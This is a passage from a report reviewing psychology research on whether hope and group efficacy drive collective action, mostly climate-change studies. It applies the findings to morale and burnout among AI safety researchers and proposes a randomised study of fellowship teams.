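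The distinction between commitment and prediction would have helped the six researchers. Each could have shown loyalty without inflating the estimate by saying, "I give it 10 percent, but I'll stay until June." The same distinction applies to the White House accord. The companies invested in certain controls, or promised to, while Zuckerberg invited the public to predict that the technology would work. The companies may have meant their promise, but that alone doesn't justify the prediction.

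People often confuse commitment to a project with confidence that it will succeed. When a respected researcher says she believes in a project, a newcomer may take it as a forecast. People can copy each other's commitments as well as their estimates of success. If five researchers join a project because a sixth did, a funder may count six judgements in its favour when there was only one. The funder could check by asking each researcher privately how likely they think the project is to succeed and whether they had decided to join before hearing about the others.

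## Whether hope makes groups act

A group might accept these dangers if hope made its members do more. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly on people in rich countries who worry about climate change, but also on protesters and people living through armed conflicts. They have rarely studied experts at work, and the evidence on AI safety workers is mainly anecdotal.

Most of their studies concern group-based hope, which a person feels on behalf of a group she belongs to. She can feel it alone, so it does not by itself amount to collective hope in Stockdale's sense.

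### How hope feels and what it does

*Hope: The experience and functions of a seemingly-positive group-based emotion* (2024), a review co-written by the psychologist Smadar Cohen-Chen, distinguishes how pleasant hope feels from its social results. Hope usually feels good and often leads to good results, but a pleasant hope can also keep someone from acting.

Hope can also coexist with unpleasant feelings. In one of Cohen-Chen's earlier studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, people who hoped for peace tended to favour information that supported it, and people who felt fear tended to favour information against it. Yet the two feelings were almost unrelated (*r* = −0.02), so more fearful people were not noticeably less hopeful. This fits Stockdale's view that hope does not drive out fear.

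Two experiments in the review suggest that hope helps people to persist. In the first, people endured painfully cold water for longer when they had credible information about how much time was left. In the second, investors became more willing to sell stocks that were losing money after researchers reduced their hope. Persistence was useful in the first experiment but costly in the second. Hope might likewise help an AI safety researcher finish a hard project, or keep them on it when they should start a better one.

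### Hope and group efficacy

Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren (2018) studied group efficacy, members' belief that their group can reach its goal by acting together. They expected it to motivate people to act only when change seemed possible. In their first experiment, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, they tried to strengthen participants' belief in their group's efficacy. This had no effect on participants' willingness to take collective action, perhaps because there was so little hope of peace.

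Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren then ran two experiments on issues where hope was neither high nor low, the privatisation of health services in Britain and gun control in the United States. This time they varied both hope and group efficacy. According to the 2024 review, efficacy increased people's intentions to act only when hope was high. They concluded that people need hope before it matters to them whether their group is effective.

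Simple calculation could produce the same pattern. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that reform is possible, and a message raises her estimate of her group's chance of winning, if reform is possible, from 20 to 40 percent. Her overall estimate rises from 10 to 20 percent. For a second campaigner, who thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that reform is possible, the same message would raise the overall estimate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent and give her little more reason to march. Their different estimates of whether reform is possible would be enough to explain why the message moved one and not the other. The experiments therefore leave open whether someone like Carol, who works hard on a plan she gives less than a 10 percent chance, would also need a favourable view of that chance.

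Greenaway, Cichocka and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling hopeful inspires support for social change*, came closer to isolating the feeling of hope in four studies. In the first, with 274 people in two countries, more hopeful participants supported social change more. In the second, with 165 people, hope predicted support even after the researchers allowed for other emotions. In the third, with 100 people, they also ruled out a generally good mood as the explanation. In the fourth, an experiment with 58 people, they made some participants feel hopeful about something unrelated to politics and others feel happy. The hopeful participants were more supportive of social change in relations between Native and non-Native Americans.

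Fifty-eight people is a very small sample for such a conclusion. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a brief change of mood. The result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

If this finding holds, it should also worry forecasters. In all four studies, hope seemed to work by making people think that social equality was more achievable. In the experiment, participants' hope came from an unrelated source that gave them no information about equality, so they may have acted on an estimate that they had raised without evidence.

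### When good news weakens the will to act

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of such progress would encourage people to do more. They first surveyed 574 people and found that the motivation to reduce emissions was strongly correlated with negative emotions and much more weakly with hopeful ones. They then gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress on emissions.

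Readers of the optimistic message felt less distressed and less at risk than readers of the pessimistic one, so the message motivated them less. It also did not give them the stronger sense of efficacy that advocates of hopeful messages had predicted. Because the comparison is between good news and bad news, the difference in motivation may be due more to the pessimistic message raising it than to the optimistic message lowering it. In this report's terms, the message also offered optimism more than hope. Someone who learns that a danger is shrinking has a reason to worry less about it and may reasonably decide that her effort is more useful elsewhere.

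Two national surveys of Americans in 2013 help to show which kinds of hope are associated with action. In the first, researchers asked 674 people who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful that humanity could reduce it. The most common answer, from 17 percent of those who replied, was that they were not hopeful. The next most common answers were that people were making an effort (16 percent) and that awareness was rising (15 percent). When asked about their doubts, a quarter said that other people did not care enough or had other priorities.

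The researchers turned these answers into a questionnaire for 1,310 people. Constructive hope was the belief that people would deal with the problem, and false hope the belief that nature, God or technology would do it for them. Constructive doubt was the worry that people would not do enough, and fatalistic doubt the belief that nothing they did could help. The researchers then calculated how well each attitude predicted support for climate policies and willingness to take political action, with the other three held constant:

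| Attitude | Support for policies | Intention to act politically |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | −0.25 | −0.29 |

Constructive hope also predicted political intentions more strongly among people with more constructive doubt, at roughly 0.27 for those with much more doubt than average and roughly 0.03 for those with much less. A member of an AI safety group who hopes governments will act may therefore be more useful if she also worries that they won't.

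The questionnaire did not quite measure hope as philosophers define it. People scored high on constructive hope if they agreed that humanity *would* rise to the occasion, which is a prediction. The false-hope questions included the claim that nobody needs to worry. Someone who believes that has no reason to act, whatever she feels, so one would expect false hope to go with inaction. The survey also collected all its data at one time, so it cannot rule out that people became more hopeful after getting involved.

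What people hope for can matter as much as how hopeful they are. *A Darker Side of Hope* reports four studies in which members of disadvantaged groups who hoped for harmony with the advantaged group were less motivated to take collective action. According to the 2024 review, the groups included Palestinian citizens of Israel and Black Americans, and hope for equality was not linked to lower motivation in the same way. A person who hopes to get along with a powerful group may avoid confronting it. An AI safety campaigner who hopes for good relations with AI companies could be reluctant to confront them for the same reason, while one who hopes for enforceable rules might not be.

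### Fear and efficacy in 63 countries

In the largest experiment on the subject, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. The experiment did not test hope directly, but one intervention used "doom and gloom" material to produce negative emotions, and another was about the effectiveness of collective action.

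The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also gave participants a dull task, picking out combinations of digits on up to eight pages. Each completed page paid for a real tree. The two interventions did well on different measures:

| Outcome | Negative emotions | Collective efficacy |
|---|---|---|
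| Belief in climate change | At most 2.3 points above the control group | At most 2.3 points above; raised belief even among some sceptics |
| Support for policies | Lower among people who began with low to moderate belief | Higher among people who began with moderate to high belief |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1 percent higher, the largest gain | A smaller gain, if any |
| Trees planted | Fewer than in the control group | No more than in the control group |

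The limit of 2.3 points is the gain from the most successful intervention on belief, which made climate change feel closer to home.

Fear from reading about a disaster produced the largest effect in the experiment, but only on the easiest action, sharing a post, which takes seconds. When participants had to work for each tree planted, the frightened ones did less than those who had read a passage of literature. The bad news may have made planting a tree seem futile.

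The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may simply have been short of time or patience. Some of the reductions remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this. The task also left little room for improvement, because 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages.

In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. Organisers who feel sure that a hopeful or frightening talk will make their colleagues work harder are probably overconfident.

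### What the climate studies add up to

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined the results of 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, defined broadly to include intentions, actions and support for policies. Across the 39 studies that measured people's hope, more hopeful people were somewhat more engaged (*r* = 0.18). Squaring that correlation shows that differences in hope accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in engagement.

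The correlation varied widely around this average, depending on what people were hopeful about. Hope about actions that people could take themselves or join in correlated with engagement at 0.40, and hope about climate change in general at only 0.13. When people were hopeful because they thought climate change was not a serious problem, the correlation was −0.40. This evidence suggests that the engagement of an AI safety group's members will be more closely tied to their hope for projects they are working on than to their hope that humanity will survive.

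Correlations cannot show that hope caused any of this, so the experiments matter more. Researchers had tried 33 ways of making people more hopeful, and on average these increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the hopeful group would be more engaged than a random person from the control group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The 2024 review calls the causal effect non-significant, but Geiger and colleagues found it just significant (*p* = 0.04). Either way it is close to zero, and a new experiment with a different message could easily find a moderate benefit or some harm.

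The most common hopeful message tells people that society can solve the problem. Its average effect was 0.05 and could easily have been due to chance. The best results, averaging 0.49, came from two longer programmes, a training course for environmental educators and a climate simulation. Neither programme had a control group, so these results are less encouraging for people who run fellowships than their size suggests. The researchers compared participants' answers with their earlier ones, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the programmes or whether hope contributed to it.

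If hope were what increased engagement, the methods that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. That pattern depended on a single unusual study. Without it, the relationship disappeared, and the slight remaining trend was negative. In an experiment with Canadian students, for example, the most effective message combined a sense of efficacy with a warning about losses, although another message produced more hope.

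The belief that action will be effective may make people both hopeful and active, without hope itself causing them to act. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that hopeful people were no more engaged than others, and sometimes less, when the researchers controlled for this belief.

Later research is more favourable to hope but has not settled whether hope causes groups to act. *When Does Hope Drive Social Change?* (2026), a broader review, concludes that hope usually goes with support for social change. The connection is stronger when people also feel fear or anger, when they hope for the same thing that the researchers measure, and when they see success as possible but not as probable. The last condition fits the AI safety community, which contains many pessimists.

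Hope may also matter more when action takes a lot of time and energy. PsyPost describes survey research in which Black American women who felt hopeful about race relations did more of this demanding kind of political work. Anger and fear were associated only with easier activities. In a 2026 report on 980 university students in Iran, past participation was more strongly associated with a sense of efficacy, and through it with the intention to act again, among more hopeful students. But among hopeful students, grievances were also associated with anger and, through it, with attempts to improve their own lives by leaving, perhaps because they could imagine a better life elsewhere.

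### Studies of people who act together

Only one of the 46 climate studies sampled climate activists. It surveyed adults involved with Extinction Rebellion, a movement founded in Britain and known for civil disobedience, about their hopes, actions and intentions. Such a survey cannot show what happens when activists voice despair to one another, which was the subject of the forum argument over "Team Despair".

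Researchers interviewed dozens of people at a climate march and found three groups. Some were hopeful and could name policies or actions that encouraged them. Others had no hope and marched out of duty. The third group said they became hopeful only when they arrived and saw how many people felt as they did. Real marchers therefore seem to resemble Stockdale's examples. Since some marchers became hopeful only after they had acted, hopeful people might be more active on average even if hope never caused anyone to act.

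Stockdale's account also requires hope to pass from one person to another. Cohen-Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this in three experiments. Participants read about a proposal to end a conflict and learned that their own side's leader had expressed hope about it. The leader's hope made participants more hopeful and more willing to accept the proposal in a dispute over British tuition fees and in an imaginary war with aliens. In the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it made only left-wing participants more hopeful. Hope seems to spread most easily to people who are already inclined to share it. A hopeful director may therefore make her optimistic staff more hopeful without changing how the pessimists feel.

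Such an effect can last. Israeli participants in a five-hour workshop learned that groups can change, and six months later they were more hopeful and more willing to make concessions for peace than people who had attended a different workshop or none. This is stronger evidence than the two climate programmes provide, because the study had comparison groups and a long follow-up. However, it measured only attitudes, and participants did not have to make any actual concessions.

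### Burnout among AI safety workers

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not overwork. The writer had known many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The writer thought that working on something that will probably fail, when failure means death, would obviously make people miserable. Akash also knew people who struggled to stay motivated when success seemed unlikely.

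These observations deserve some weight, since people close to a community notice things that outsiders miss. But the writer counted no cases and did not compare hopeless colleagues with hopeful ones who worked the same hours. Time off can also fail for many other reasons, such as when a researcher returns to the same insecure funding or the same manager, or has an untreated illness.

Hopelessness is a symptom of depression and may also cause it, and the writer suggested two ways to tell which it is. Someone who feels hopeless about everything, including plans unrelated to AI, is more likely to be hopeless because she is depressed. She can also look back over several years. If she was always pessimistic about AI but only recently became unhappy, her pessimism is probably not the explanation. Both checks are sensible, though a depressed person may not remember her earlier moods accurately.

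The writer's advice varies in quality. The writer told people to choose work they enjoy, which would help even if the work fails, and to stop if they honestly conclude that their work is too unlikely to help. The writer also suggested spending a few minutes a day imagining that one's plan succeeds, seeking out hopeful people, and asking hopeless friends to talk less about it for a while. That last request might protect one person's mood, but it would also encourage a team to hide its doubts.

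A reader replied that people who work on animal welfare suffer from the same hopelessness, and warned that stories of doom can make it worse. If that is right, fear of extinction can't be the only cause. Another might be that both groups face huge problems, make slow progress and have little power over the people who could solve them.

None of this measures morale, and departures would not measure it well either, because not all of them reflect a loss of hope. A researcher might resign because she has burned out, found a better way to help, or followed the forum writer's advice and given up on a plan that was not working.

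### From campaigns to research teams

Most of the experiments measured what people said they would do. Intentions can be a misleading guide to behaviour. In the 63-country experiment, the message that most increased sharing reduced the work people did for trees. Geiger and colleagues did not find that effects on behaviour were generally smaller than effects on intentions. If anything, they were larger (0.19 against 0.05), but the difference was not statistically significant. The measured actions were small, and nobody has shown that an inspiring message keeps a person working on a hard problem for five years.

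Campaigns and research teams also gain from hope in different ways. Suppose a hopeful message persuades 2 more people in every 100 to take part. A campaign that reaches 100,000 supporters gains 2,000 participants. At an institute with 50 researchers, the same effect amounts to one person, and all 50 already work there. The institute needs its researchers to choose good problems, notice their mistakes and stay long enough to learn the field. Hardly any of these studies measured those things, so PauseAI can learn more from them than a laboratory can.

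A survey of people who currently work in AI safety could be badly misleading because it leaves out those who quit. Imagine that 200 researchers join the field, 100 of them hopeful and 100 not. Within two years, 10 of the hopeful researchers and 40 of the others leave. If everyone who stayed works equally hard, a survey of them will show no connection between hope and effort, although people without hope were four times as likely to leave. To detect that difference, a study would have to follow people from the time they join and keep in touch with those who leave.

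### A test with AI safety teams

A better study would vary hope and action separately and then observe what people do. Several fellowship programmes could together recruit 126 teams of five for six months. Half the teams, chosen at random, would begin with a two-hour discussion of what would have to go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and which part of it they could work on. The other half would attend a two-hour technical talk. A second random draw within each half would assign some teams to spend their first fortnight completing a small experiment together, and the others to do similar work individually.

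Members would answer anonymous questions before the study, after the fortnight and every month. Separate questions would cover how likely they think humanity is to avoid catastrophe, how favourably they view that chance, and how effective they think their team is. Reviewers who did not know which teams had done what would score each member's work, including well-documented failures and plans changed in response to evidence. A year later, the organisers would contact everyone, including people who had left the field.

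If hope leads to action, members who had the hopeful discussion should do better work in the following months, or stay longer, however they spent the first fortnight. If action leads to hope, the teams that ran an experiment together should become more hopeful, with or without the discussion. Both could be true. If members worked harder only where their sense of efficacy rose, efficacy would be the more likely cause, though the study could not prove this because it did not assign efficacy at random. A rise in members' credence after the discussion would be a warning sign, unless they had learned something that justified it.

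The study would need all 126 teams because members of a team influence one another, so five teammates provide less information than five strangers. If teammates' scores correlate at 0.2, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. It would need almost 9,000 people to detect an effect as small as the climate average of 0.08. No set of fellowships is likely to recruit that many, and an effect that small would make little difference to a team of five.
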